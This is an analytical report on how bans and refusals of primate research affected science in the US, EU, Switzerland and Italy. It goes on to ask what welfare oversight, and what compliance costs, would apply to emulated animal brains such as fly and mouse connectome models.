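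An approval delay ends when permission arrives, but a delay caused by a ban lasts until scientists find another way to answer the question or someone lifts the ban, and neither may ever happen.

### The end of chimpanzee research in the United States

The figure of 53 comes from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011). NIH asked for the report after a public row over its plan to move chimpanzees from New Mexico, where nobody did invasive experiments on them, to a research centre in Texas. The report found that most biomedical research on chimpanzees had become unnecessary, because scientists could use other animals, cell cultures, computer models or human volunteers.

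The committee wanted NIH to fund a biomedical experiment on chimpanzees only if no other model would do, the experiment would be unethical on people, and going without it would significantly slow or prevent important progress against a life-threatening or debilitating condition. Two uses might qualify: finishing some monoclonal antibodies already in development, and testing a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C, on which the committee split evenly. It also warned that cutting off all funding immediately could cause "unacceptable losses to research programs".

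NIH stopped funding new chimpanzee projects in December 2011 but let scientists continue those it already funded. A working group then checked the current projects against the committee's criteria. It recommended ending about half of them, including six of nine invasive experiments and five of 13 studies of behaviour or genomes, according to Scientific American's *NIH Told to Retire Most Research Chimps* (January 2013). Some of the others could continue only if they met certain conditions.

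In its *Announcement of Agency Decision* (2013), NIH said it would retire most of its chimpanzees and keep about 50 for research that met certain criteria. It gave hepatitis C as an example of research that could justify using them. But NIH (2015) reported that it had approved no new biomedical project on chimpanzees since June 2013, and it dropped its plan to keep 50. Meanwhile, the US Fish and Wildlife Service had classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so scientists needed a permit for any research that could harm them. NIH knew of nobody who had applied for one. According to Dev's *NIH Issues Notice on Research Involving Chimpanzees*, from May 2016 NIH would fund new chimpanzee research only if it was non-invasive, such as observing behavior.

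NIH took the lack of projects as a sign that scientists no longer needed chimpanzees. It was probably right about much of the research. Companies had already been using fewer chimpanzees, and NIH estimated that lifetime care for one chimpanzee cost $300,000–500,000. NIH had also stopped breeding chimpanzees in 1995, so the federally funded research population would largely have died out by 2037 anyway. But scientists had little reason to prepare applications they expected to fail, so the lack of new projects doesn't show how much research they would have done under the old rules.

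The Texas Biomedical Research Institute, which housed 91 chimpanzees that NIH supported but did not own, warned in 2013 that the cuts would slow urgently needed medical advances. Hepatitis C is the best case for checking this, because hepatitis accounted for 44 of the 110 chimpanzee projects that NIH funded from 2001 to 2010, more than any other subject.

### Hepatitis C research without chimpanzees

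Hepatitis C naturally infects only humans, and chimpanzees are the only other animals in which scientists can properly study the infection. Even so, drugs now cure more than 90% of patients, according to Kennedy, Wolfisberg and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Norway rat hepacivirus reporter for high-throughput quantification*. But about 50 million people still have chronic infections, and many have never been diagnosed or can't afford the drugs. *In vivo and in vitro recombinant systems of a novel variant*, from September 2025, puts deaths at over 250,000 a year. A vaccine could prevent many of these deaths, but no effective one exists.

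The ban may have slowed the search for a hepatitis C vaccine. *Hepatitis C Vaccines, Antibodies, and T Cells*, a 2018 review, reports that both vaccines then in clinical trials had first proved effective in chimpanzees, and that the moratorium had ended such testing. By 2025 only one candidate had reached a phase II trial, where researchers get their first good evidence of whether a vaccine works, and it did not prevent chronic infection.

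This failure also weakens the case for research on chimpanzees, because the vaccine had worked in them before it failed in people. The virus is also a difficult target, because it has eight main genetic types and close to 100 subtypes, and a useful vaccine has to protect against many of them. Research might have been slow even with as many chimpanzees as scientists wanted.

Scientists have turned to a rat virus related to hepatitis C. It causes long-lasting liver infections in animals with working immune systems, which the earlier mouse models lacked. Kennedy and colleagues gave the virus a small tag that produces light in a laboratory test, so researchers can measure how well antibodies block the virus without counting infected cells by hand. But they caution that immune responses to the rat virus may not carry over directly to hepatitis C.

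Human volunteers are the closest replacement for chimpanzees. In July 2026 the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Oxford's *Recruitment under way in ground-breaking hepatitis C study* (2026) announced that patients had begun donating infected blood for the first human challenge study of hepatitis C. Researchers plan to infect healthy volunteers from 2027 and then cure them. If this works, later studies could vaccinate people before infecting them. Reliable drugs make such a study acceptable, so progress in treatment has also produced a substitute for the banned animals.

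A team with a vaccine ready for a challenge test in 2016 would have had to wait at least 11 years for one in humans, though nobody knows whether such a vaccine would have existed. For illustration, if chimpanzees had a 10% chance of bringing a successful vaccine forward by five years, the ban caused an expected delay of six months. The 2011 committee could not agree on whether chimpanzees would speed up the work at all. But with this many deaths each year, even a small chance of a long delay could matter far more than one would expect from the loss of 0.06% of NIH's projects.

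### Europe banned what it had already stopped

There was much less research for the Directive's ban on great ape experiments to stop. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report that no laboratory in the EU had experimented on chimpanzees since 1999, and the last facility to house them had ended all its research in 2004. Britain had announced in 1997 that it would not allow great ape experiments, although nobody had ever done one under its 1986 Act. When the Netherlands banned them in 2003, it exempted hepatitis C vaccine experiments that had already begun.

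The Directive also has a safeguard clause. A country can provisionally allow an experiment on great apes to help preserve the species, or to act against a life-threatening or debilitating disease in people, if no other species or method would work. The European Commission must approve the exception after consulting a committee. The clause is meant for situations like a new epidemic, so an ordinary research project would be unlikely to qualify.

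Europe's ban may have done little harm to research partly because American laboratories were still open. Between 2005 and 2010, companies and academics outside the United States funded 27 chimpanzee studies in the country, most of them on hepatitis C. If some of these funders were European, the American restrictions took away an option that European scientists had been using.

The Directive is less strict about monkeys. Scientists can use macaques for basic research, or for applied research on life-threatening or debilitating conditions, if they show that no other species would work. European neuroscientists have therefore mostly had to defend individual macaque projects rather than face a ban on all of them.

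### Two refusals in Zurich

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its authorities also weigh the harm to animals against what scientists expect to learn. In early 2006, researchers at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich jointly run, applied to do two experiments on macaques.

One experiment was designed to study how the brain gets better at seeing, according to a 2009 ruling by Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht (*BGE 135 II 405*). Four macaques would learn to judge whether a line on a screen was to the left or right of another, while electrodes recorded neurons in their visual cortex. The monkeys would sit with their heads fixed for up to four hours, and the researchers would restrict their water on test days so they would work for drops of juice. After about two years, the researchers would kill them to check where the electrodes had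 been.

The other experiment, described in the Bundesgericht's *2C_422/2008* (2009), was meant to compare cortical circuits in 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 macaques. The researchers wanted to know whether the cortex follows the same basic wiring plan in all mammals, as a step towards a general theory of how it works.

The canton's veterinary office approved both experiments in October 2006, against the advice of the canton's animal experiments commission. The commission appealed, and in February 2007 the health department withdrew permission for the work on macaques. The researchers lost in the cantonal court in 2008 and in the Federal Supreme Court in October 2009. By then they had waited three years and eight months, longer than the three years a permit would have lasted.

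The Bundesgericht held that freedom of research and animal welfare have equal rank, so the authorities had to weigh them against each other in each case. On the Swiss severity scale from 0 to 3, it accepted a rating of 2 for the cortex experiment and 3, or possibly 2, for the learning experiment. It gave extra weight to the suffering of macaques because they are so similar to humans. It considered the expected benefits low, mainly because nobody could say when, or whether, the results would help patients.

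The researchers argued that the authorities should judge the cortex work by its likely long-term results. The Bundesgericht replied that a theory of the cortex would require countless further animal experiments, and that weighing the benefits of all of them against the harm of one would distort the comparison. It therefore held that only the knowledge expected from the requested experiment could count.

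The court was right that harms and benefits have to be counted over the same experiments, but judging each experiment alone can rule out worthwhile research. Suppose a programme needs ten experiments, each causing one unit of harm, and produces knowledge worth 20 units only when the tenth is finished. The whole programme is worth doing, but an authority that judged the first experiment alone would refuse it, because it causes harm and has no benefit by itself. The programme would then never start. The authority could instead weigh the total harms and benefits of all ten experiments, but it would have to rely on a forecast about experiments that nobody has designed yet.

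The University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?* describes a 2022 case about zebra finches in which the cantonal court applied the same principle, again counting only the benefits of the individual experiment. But the court also said that basic research can prove very useful later, and that authorities may count future medical uses if scientists can give good reasons to expect them.

These refusals applied to particular projects, and the Bundesgericht said explicitly that it was not banning all primate experiments of this severity. The cortex experiment was still approved for rats and cats. But the researchers could no longer find out whether the macaque cortex followed the same plan, which was a large part of the original question.

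The two refusals hardly changed the canton's totals. In *Dringliche Anfrage (Rekurse der Kantonalen Tierversuchskommission gegen zwei Primatenversuche)* (2007), the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, the cantonal government, defended the system by pointing out that it had approved 175 new animal experiments in 2005, of which 134 were basic research. Two refusals equal about 1% of those 175 approvals. But the members of the cantonal parliament who had questioned the government said that the authorities had approved the cortex project four times since 1995. If so, a line of research more than ten years old lost approval for its monkey experiments without any change in the law.

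*Affenversuche definitiv verboten* (Maise, 2009) reported that the institute had no primate experiments left. Another of its scientists had taken a job in Göttingen, Germany, that September and moved a macaque experiment there that nobody had challenged. Kevan Martin, one of the research leaders whose work the court had stopped, called the decision a catastrophe for the institute, which would continue with birds, rats, mice and cats. The NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009) reported that both universities feared damage to Zurich's standing as a place for research. They said this when the ruling came out, before anyone could have measured such an effect.

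### Bremen and Italy

Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen, faced a similar refusal but kept working. In 2008 the city's health authority refused on ethical grounds to renew the permission for his macaque experiments. He went to court, and judges let the experiments continue during the case. A Bremen court set aside the refusal in May 2010, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court ended the dispute in his favour in 2014.

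In Zurich, the commission's appeal blocked the experiments for years before the researchers finally lost. Kreiter's dispute in Bremen lasted even longer, but it took much less time away from his research, and he won. He still had to defend his work in court for years without knowing whether it could continue, which could make it harder to recruit students or plan a long experiment.

Italy's Legislative Decree 26 of 2014, which put the Directive into national law, prohibited animal experiments on addictive drugs and on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of organs or tissue between species. Both bans were due to start in January 2017, but by early 2022 Italian lawmakers had postponed them four times, to 2020, 2021, 2022 and then July 2025.

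The Directive lets countries keep stricter rules that were in force in November 2010, but not add new ones. Italy's bans were new, so they conflicted with EU law. Many Italian scientists also opposed them.

A ban that never takes effect can still redirect research. Two of the postponements lasted only a year, while a project authorisation can last five years. An addiction researcher planning a five-year study in 2020 couldn't know whether the second year would be legal. She might have chosen another subject or another country, and nobody would have recorded her decision as an effect of the ban. Repeated postponement probably disrupted research less than enforcing the bans would have, but one long postponement would have been easier to plan around than several short ones.

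### Did primate research move from Europe to China?

Some research did move abroad, but the best-known case is hard to blame on the Directive. Nikos Logothetis, a Max Planck neuroscientist who studied vision in macaques, announced in 2020 that he was moving to Shanghai. Several things had happened to him before then.

- **Protest.** After the secret filming of 2014, he and his colleagues received insults and threats. In 2015 he said that he would stop experimenting on monkeys and work with rodents.
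- **Prosecution.** In 2018 prosecutors accused him of waiting too long to kill sick monkeys. The case ended without a conviction.
- **His employer.** The Max Planck Society restricted his work with animals while the case was open, and many neuroscientists felt that it had abandoned him.
- **Money and animals.** The Shanghai centre offered him new facilities and access to far more monkeys than he could have had in Germany.

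Animal welfare law contributed to this as the basis for the prosecution. But the Directive allowed basic research on macaques, and Logothetis had decided to stop that work before anyone charged him. Faster licensing would not have prevented the protests or the criminal case.

The supply of animals has become a stronger reason to work in China since 2020, when an export ban cut off buyers abroad but left researchers in China with large colonies nearby. A European scientist who moved after that might have done so even if Europe had no welfare rules.

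Scientists can also relocate within Europe, as one did when he moved from Zurich to Göttingen. He left a city where the authorities had turned against some macaque research for one with a national primate centre, but he also had a job offer. China has expanded almost all of its science, so growth in its primate research alone doesn't show that European rules were the cause. Estimating how much research the rules drove away would require comparing the growth of primate research in China and Europe with that of fields that use no animals.

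### New limits on monkey research in the United States

When NIH ended its support for biomedical research on chimpanzees in 2015, it said it would continue to support research on other primates. Federal support for monkey research has since weakened too. In November 2025 the journal Science reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was ending all of its monkey research, including work on HIV. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration proposed letting the makers of many monoclonal antibodies shorten or skip long toxicity tests on monkeys. In February 2026 the board of Oregon Health & Science University voted to negotiate with NIH about turning its primate research centre into a sanctuary.

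These decisions would probably have very different effects. The Food and Drug Administration wants to drop tests that it thinks other evidence can replace, so companies may save time and money. Closing a laboratory or a primate centre ends every experiment there, including any that scientists can't do another way. Some of that work could move to other American centres if they have enough space and monkeys.

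### What made a ban costly

Whether researchers had a substitute mattered most. Drug companies could develop new monoclonal antibodies without chimpanzees, so losing the animals did them little harm. Vaccine researchers had no good substitute in 2011 and were still building one in 2026. Whether a substitute is adequate also depends on the research question. Rats and cats were good enough for studying rat and cat cortex, but they couldn't show what was special about primate cortex.

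Bans caused more immediate disruption when more work was under way. Europe lost almost nothing when it banned great ape experiments, and NIH reduced its losses by letting scientists continue projects it had already funded. In Zurich, the refusal disrupted a programme that had been running for a decade. A ban on a field that has barely begun can seem to do little harm because it interrupts no experiments, but it prevents research that scientists would otherwise have proposed.

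Exceptions helped when scientists could use them. The Dutch exemption protected particular experiments that had already started. NIH's planned reserve of 50 chimpanzees was harder to justify. NIH estimated that lifetime care for that many animals would cost $15–25 million, and after two years it had approved no new biomedical projects that would use them. Europe's safeguard clause costs almost nothing to keep, but it doesn't provide any chimpanzees. If a new disease made an experiment on them necessary, European scientists would have to find the animals, somewhere to house them and people who knew how to work with them before they could use the clause.

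## What welfare oversight does emulation research meet now, and what has been proposed?

Animal welfare rules protect the living mouse whose brain a team records, but not the software the team builds from it. If a laboratory had a perfect mouse emulation, its staff could give it simulated electric shocks without permission from an IACUC or a European authority. Nobody has such an emulation yet, and today's fly models very probably feel nothing. Proposals for handling future, more capable models range from a written self-assessment to a worldwide moratorium, and most give little detail about what laboratory staff would do day to day.

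### Where the animal rules stop

These rules apply only to work that uses animals. The NIH Policy protects only live vertebrates, and the European Union's Directive protects only live vertebrates and cephalopods, so neither applies to running a program, even if it causes pain. The Directive also stops protecting an animal once it has been killed, which is roughly when an emulation team starts to build its model.

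The Animal Welfare Act's definition of an animal, in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, is broader in that it includes dead animals as well as live ones and lets the Secretary of Agriculture add species. But the Secretary can add only warm-blooded species, so probably couldn't bring emulations under the Act unless Congress changed it.

Suppose the neuroscientist with the twenty mice decides to model the cortex she has recorded, and also wants the brain of one more mouse that she hasn't experimented on. Only some of this work needs approval.

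| Step | European Union | United States, with NIH money |
|---|---|---|
| Recording neurons in living mice | Project authorisation | IACUC approval |
| Killing another mouse only for its brain | No project authorisation, but the killing must be humane | IACUC approval |
| Imaging the brain and tracing its wiring | None | None |
| Fitting and running the model | None | None |

She may have to go back to the first step several times. Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as a loop, in which researchers use a model's errors to decide what to measure next. They also think recording alone often can't determine how a model should behave, so researchers will have to switch particular neurons on and off in living animals. Existing animal research rules can therefore slow an emulation project even if no rule ever protects the emulation itself.

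So far these rules have slowed few emulation projects, because the most complete models are of worms and flies, which neither system protects. According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg predicted that researchers would start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies and then move on to mice. Researchers will face more paperwork as they move on to fish and mice.

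European law could also push scientists towards emulations, because it requires them to replace animal experiments with other methods wherever possible. If a mouse emulation became good enough to answer a question about pain, a scientist might have to use it instead of mice, and no authority would then review what she did to it.

### What there is to protect so far

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten features, and none scored highly on all ten. Models of the worm *C. elegans* connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and reproduce some basic behaviours. But researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, which limits how well they can check the activity of the other neurons in a model.

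Fly models are larger, and *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a simple one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses in the wiring diagram and multiplying by a single number found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread to neurons involved in feeding, so the wiring alone evidently carries a lot of information about what a fly does.

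In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a model of this type controlling a simulated fly body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model's 139,255 neurons made the body walk, turn and groom its antennae. The model's connections never change, so it can't learn or form memories.

In September, *5 amazing visuals* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. The map has more than 166,000 neurons. Because it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, it makes connecting a simulated brain to a simulated body easier. Within days, developers were using the map to play the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). By the end of the month there were hundreds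 of such demonstrations, according to *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026).

Mineault looked for the source code of these projects and found that most did not use the fly's circuits to turn what it senses into movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a virtual reality rhythm game, had been trained heavily on one song. It couldn't play others and made little use of vision. Other developers had attached a flexible learning program that produced most of the behavior.

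These demonstrations are weak emulations, but they show how hard it would be to regulate good ones. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and the data are free to download, so a hobbyist could do this work at home, where university committees would never see it.

Researchers have better recordings of fish brains than of fly brains, but their fish models are less complete. In larval zebrafish they can record about 80% of the brain at once, though too slowly to catch every time a neuron fires. By September 2025 they had imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, but were still correcting the tracing of neurons. Most fish models covered particular circuits, such as one that helps control eye position. Others had a simulated body and reproduced how fish swim along with moving scenery.

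Emulating a mouse brain is much further away. Scientists can record about a million mouse neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and current mapping projects aim for 2–3% of its volume. People who build larger models of mouse cortex use algorithms to guess most of the connections, so their models don't copy any particular mouse.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second, which one advanced graphics chip can provide. It would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip has. A few connected chips might therefore be enough, and once one team had the data, many others could run the emulation.

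Nearly all of these models leave out most neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. In mammals this includes the body's own opioids, which dampen pain, and dopamine, which is involved in motivation. Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious. Webb thinks the fly models are unlikely to be sentient, but feels something is wrong with the games people play with them.

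### Sandberg's argument from analogy

The most direct case for protecting animal emulations comes from Sandberg, whose 2014 paper proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. We should not hurt a mouse without good reason. Philosophers disagree about why, but most accept that how we treat animals matters morally.
2. An emulation copies the workings of the mouse's brain, so it might also copy whatever makes the mouse suffer.
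3. People are unlikely to agree on whether software can suffer, and nobody has an easy way to prove it.
4. Wrongly assuming that it can't suffer could lead us to cause a great deal of pain, while we can often avoid the risk by changing the experiment.
5. Until we know more, we should therefore assume that an emulated animal may have the same capacity to feel as the original, and treat it accordingly.

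In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) concluded that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation, and called for "virtual lab animal ethics".

The US Government Principles tell scientists to consider that procedures painful to people may also be painful to other animals, "unless the contrary is established". Sandberg extends this analogy from animals to emulations of them. European lawmakers were more demanding when they added cephalopods to the Directive, citing scientific evidence that these animals can feel pain. If they applied the same standard to emulations, they might wait for evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

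*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* uses a related argument to reach a stronger conclusion. It argues that two beings can deserve different moral treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar moral consideration. The paper mentions a version of the argument for mammals but does not develop it. That version would support protecting a perfect mouse emulation, but would leave open whether a model without opioids or memory was similar enough to a mouse. Sandberg's argument is more useful for such models because it addresses what to do when we can't tell which differences are relevant.

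A laboratory that followed Sandberg's proposal would plan an experiment on an emulated mouse much as it would on a live one. Staff would first ask how much the experiment would hurt a live mouse, whether the result would justify that pain, and whether a less painful version would work. According to Live Science, he suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

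Both methods could sometimes be easier than treating a live animal. A programmer could silence the neurons that detect injury without injecting a drug or causing side effects in the liver. But a model that doesn't simulate opioids can't respond to virtual morphine. Removing the pain system makes the model a less faithful copy, and may make it useless for studying fear, injury or painkillers. In those experiments the laboratory would have to justify the pain, as it does with live mice.

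Sandberg also points out that people can pause an emulation, delete it or restore it from a backup, so its "death" may matter less than an animal's. A laboratory might stop any run in which activity in the pain circuits passed a set limit. Restoring an earlier copy would remove the memory of the pain, but any suffering would still have happened.

If the law treated emulations like the animals they copy, it would leave the same gaps in protection. Experiments on a faithful fly emulation would need no approval, because experiments on real flies need none. An American company without federal money could experiment freely on an emulated laboratory mouse, as it already can on a real one.

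The analogy could also give an emulation too little protection. A flawed scan of a healthy mouse might produce an emulation that feels constant pain or confusion. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines could suffer from their own deficits and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, asks whether it is right to discard imperfect emulations while selecting the best model. A team might create thousands of them in a week of fitting, so a duty to check each one would require many more checks than a duty to check only the final version.

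### The objection that software does not feel

A good enough emulation would feel pain if pain depends only on how a brain processes information, but it might not if pain also depends on what the brain is made of. Critics of these proposals can object that a simulated pain needn't hurt, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. That comparison isn't decisive, because a simulated calculator really does add numbers, and pain might be more like adding.

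Theories of consciousness differ on whether an emulation could be conscious. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system, and its leading supporters think that an ordinary computer would not be conscious even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. On that view, a regulator would need to know what hardware an emulation runs on. This already has some practical relevance, since *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) concerns running the fly's wiring on a chip modeled on networks of neurons.

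Sandberg replies that we should act cautiously because we don't know which view is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a mouse emulation can feel pain, and a laboratory runs a painful experiment on 10,000 copies of it. The expected number of suffering mice is 100, though the actual number would probably be either zero or 10,000 because the copies are alike. Most researchers would want a strong reason before taking that risk with live mice.

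But uncertainty alone can't justify protecting every simulation, since nobody can completely rule out that even a spreadsheet has feelings. Sandberg doesn't suggest protecting them all. He told Live Science that he once wondered whether he was killing a neural network by turning off his computer, then realised that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on as he walked. Any workable rule needs a threshold somewhere between that network and a mouse.

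Mineault's confidence about fly models is a reason to set the threshold above today's models, but it doesn't help us decide what to do about an emulated mouse with a working body, opioids and memory. It would also help to set the threshold early, because a laboratory that has run a mouse emulation for five years without review will probably resist being told it needed approval. Sandberg worries that institutions find it convenient to treat simulations as morally unimportant, and that once they do, people will have an interest in keeping it that way.

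### Thresholds, committees and moratoriums

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel and is enough to work out what might harm it. He proposes that candidates get precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, help judge what is proportionate. For AI, he suggests licensing organisations whose work might create a sentience candidate, on condition that they follow a code of practice.

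An emulation laboratory under this system would need a licence, and would have to be open about its work and follow the code. The licence would apply to the organisation, so a scientist might not need separate permission for each experiment. The code could still require such permission, however. Nobody has yet written a code for mouse emulations.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, is written mainly for companies that develop AI. It recommends that they acknowledge AI welfare as a serious issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, prepare policies for treating those systems appropriately, and put a particular person in charge of this work. It names the IACUC and the boards that review research on human subjects as partial models for oversight.

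At minimum, an emulation laboratory would need a responsible member of staff, a written assessment of each major model and a plan for what to do if the assessment raised concerns. If it also copied the IACUC, its scientists would have to write protocols and wait for a committee's approval before starting an experiment. This is a big difference, because scientists can keep working while a model is being assessed.

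An IACUC might be better suited to overseeing emulated animals than chatbots. A chatbot can write "that hurts" because it learned from people who wrote it. If an emulated mouse limps or stops eating, the cause is circuitry copied from a real mouse, and veterinarians know what those signs mean in real mice. A veterinarian could therefore say which experiments would hurt the original mouse, though not whether the emulation felt anything.

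*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, proposes that organisations try to build conscious systems only if this would significantly help people to understand AI consciousness or prevent suffering, and only with effective ways to limit the risk. It also recommends that they proceed in stages, consult outside experts, take care over what they publish, and avoid overconfident claims about what they have made.

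An emulation team that adopted these principles might stop for an outside review before moving from flies to fish, and again before moving to mice. It would need no new permission within each stage. The principles are voluntary, so a team in a hurry could ignore them.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a much stricter rule, a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. This category ban would probably cover a serious attempt at a mouse emulation, since many of the people making the attempt think a faithful copy could be conscious. A laboratory would have no paperwork to complete, but it would have to stop before its models became good enough to be worth protecting. That point would be hard to identify, because the moratorium depends on what researchers know about a risk that nobody can measure.

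The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* calls for safety review, transparency and accountability, with oversight in place before it is needed. The framework shows that some supporters of emulation accept the case for oversight. However, its summary sets out themes rather than duties, so a laboratory could endorse all of it without changing its experiments. The field's main technical survey, by Zanichelli and colleagues, deliberately leaves out ethics and consciousness.

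Chomanski treats the vulnerability of emulated minds, including animal-like ones, as a problem of designing institutions. He favours several competing bodies over one central authority. Competition could help if a careless committee lost the public's trust, but laboratories might also look for the most lenient committee, and the emulation can't complain or move to another laboratory.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If every university set up its own committee, most committees would have almost nothing to review and few members who understood the models. Several laboratories could share a committee instead, or an existing IACUC could review the occasional emulation protocol with help from a computational neuroscientist.

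## Which costs of animal oversight would carry over to emulations?

If regulators applied today's animal rules to emulated mice, laboratories would avoid most of the cost of physical care, such as cages and feed, and software could do much of the inspection and record keeping. But most of the paperwork would remain, including writing protocols, and researchers would still have to wait for approval. They would also have to work out how to tell whether an emulation is in distress and whether each copy of it counts as a separate animal.

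Most of the savings would go to institutions rather than scientists. Housing and staff training made up more than half of the European Commission's estimate of the Directive's cost, and both expenses would shrink. But American scientists said preparing protocols took more of their time than any other duty under the animal rules, and they would have about as much to write for an emulation.

The table compares the cost of each duty for an emulated mouse with its cost for a live one, assuming the same level of oversight. Nobody has run such a system, so the last column is a guess based on how the duties work for live animals.

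| Duty | Counterpart for an emulation | Cost compared with live mice |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol writing | A plan of the runs, the stimuli and the conditions for stopping | About the same |
| Committee review | The same review, plus someone who understands the model | More |
| Amendments | Approval for changes to the model, the stimuli or the number of runs | More |
| Training | Learning to run, monitor and stop the model | Less |
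| Inspection | Automatic checks of logs, and audits of the logging software | Less |
| Housing | Computing, storage, and a simulated body and surroundings | Less |
| Veterinary care | Watching for faults in the model that might cause suffering | Less |
| Record keeping | Automatic logs | Less |
| Counting subjects | Counting copies, runs or hours of simulated time | More |
| Severity classification | Judging how much a procedure might hurt the emulation | More |
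| Humane endpoints | Automatic rules for pausing a run | More to design, less to apply |

### What would be cheaper

Live mice cost money every day, even when nobody is experimenting on them. According to the University at Albany's *Care & Use of Animals*, if a protocol expires before the committee renews it, all work with the animals must stop, including breeding. The scientist can move the animals to a holding protocol, but can't charge their daily care to a research grant. A laboratory whose emulation protocol had expired could save the model to disk and pay only for storage.

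Running the model may be expensive, though. One simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons, used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to *CerebroSim* (2026). The laboratory would have to pay for this computing even without welfare rules, so only the extra computing that the rules required would be a compliance cost. They might, for example, require every emulated mouse to have a simulated body, a nest and other mice for company. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers don't yet routinely connect their models to bodies and surroundings, so such a rule could cost far more to follow than one requiring bigger cages for live mice.

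Software could replace many laboratory visits by comparing every run with the protocol and refusing to start one that used a stronger shock or more copies than the committee had approved. But the software could check only the computers it was installed on, and copying an emulation to another machine and experimenting on it there would be easier to hide than a mouse colony. The committee would therefore need to control who could copy the model, which is closer to computer security than to an IACUC's current work.

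Complete records would also take up too much space. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple mouse model would take up one to two terabytes, so saving its full state once every simulated minute would fill 1.4 to 2.9 petabytes per simulated day. The laboratory would have to record only selected signals and decide in advance which ones might reveal suffering.

A humane endpoint is a sign, chosen before the experiment, at which staff must relieve an animal's suffering, if necessary by killing it. A common one for mice is losing a fifth of their body weight, which staff notice only if they weigh the mice. A program could check an emulation many times a second and pause it immediately. But researchers would still have to choose the right sign. The laboratory loses data and computing time if the program pauses the emulation too readily, and the emulation has already suffered if the pause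 comes too late.

Switching off an emulation's pain pathway could replace painkillers, but only if researchers understand the model well enough to know that they have removed the pain and not just the reaction to it. An animal given a paralysing drug without an anaesthetic lies still but may feel everything, and an emulation that has stopped flinching could also still be in pain.

Staff would need fewer practical skills. *Animal Models in Neuroscience* lists four groups who need training: people who perform procedures, design studies, care for animals or kill them. Emulation laboratories would have little need for the last two groups, and the people performing procedures wouldn't have to learn surgery. Some written rules would also become irrelevant. ACHE's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Guidelines* (2026), the rulebook of a group of medical colleges in Arkansas, has chapters on prolonged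 restraint and on drugs that are not of pharmaceutical grade, which would hardly matter for software. Its chapters on pilot studies and suspending protocols would still be useful. But staff would have to learn to recognise signs of trouble in a model, and nobody can write that training until researchers know what the signs are.

### What would be more expensive

Laboratory staff check live mice for weight loss, a hunched posture, a rough coat and unwillingness to move. Software has no accepted signs of distress. A brain model without a body can't hunch, and one with a body shows a symptom only if programmers have included its cause. A simulated mouse won't lose weight, for example, unless someone has simulated its digestion.

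Researchers could look at the model's neurons instead, but neurons that detect injury can keep firing in an anaesthetised animal, so their activity doesn't prove the animal is in pain. Several signs together, such as activity in the brain regions involved in pain, avoidance of whatever caused it, and a drop in both after a simulated painkiller, would be better evidence. Long and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI systems, inspired by the "marker method" that scientists use to judge whether animals are likely to be conscious. They warn that mistakes in either direction could do serious harm.

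To test a measure of distress, scientists would probably have to compare emulated mice with live mice in pain, and a committee would have to approve those experiments too. The measure would also mean little if the emulation were inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard way to test accuracy. Laboratories could share the results, so most of the cost would not recur with each project. Until someone did this research, each committee would have to judge for itself whether an emulation was in distress.

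Uncertainty about distress would also slow review. Under UConn Health's *Methods of Reviewing Protocols* (2026), a designated reviewer handles protocols in the two lower pain categories, while the full committee reviews those in the two higher ones. A committee that couldn't tell how much an experiment might hurt an emulation would probably choose a high category to be safe. At the University at Albany, the full committee meets once a month and asks for applications three weeks ahead. A scientist who missed the September 28, 2026 deadline by one day would have waited 48 days for the next available meeting.

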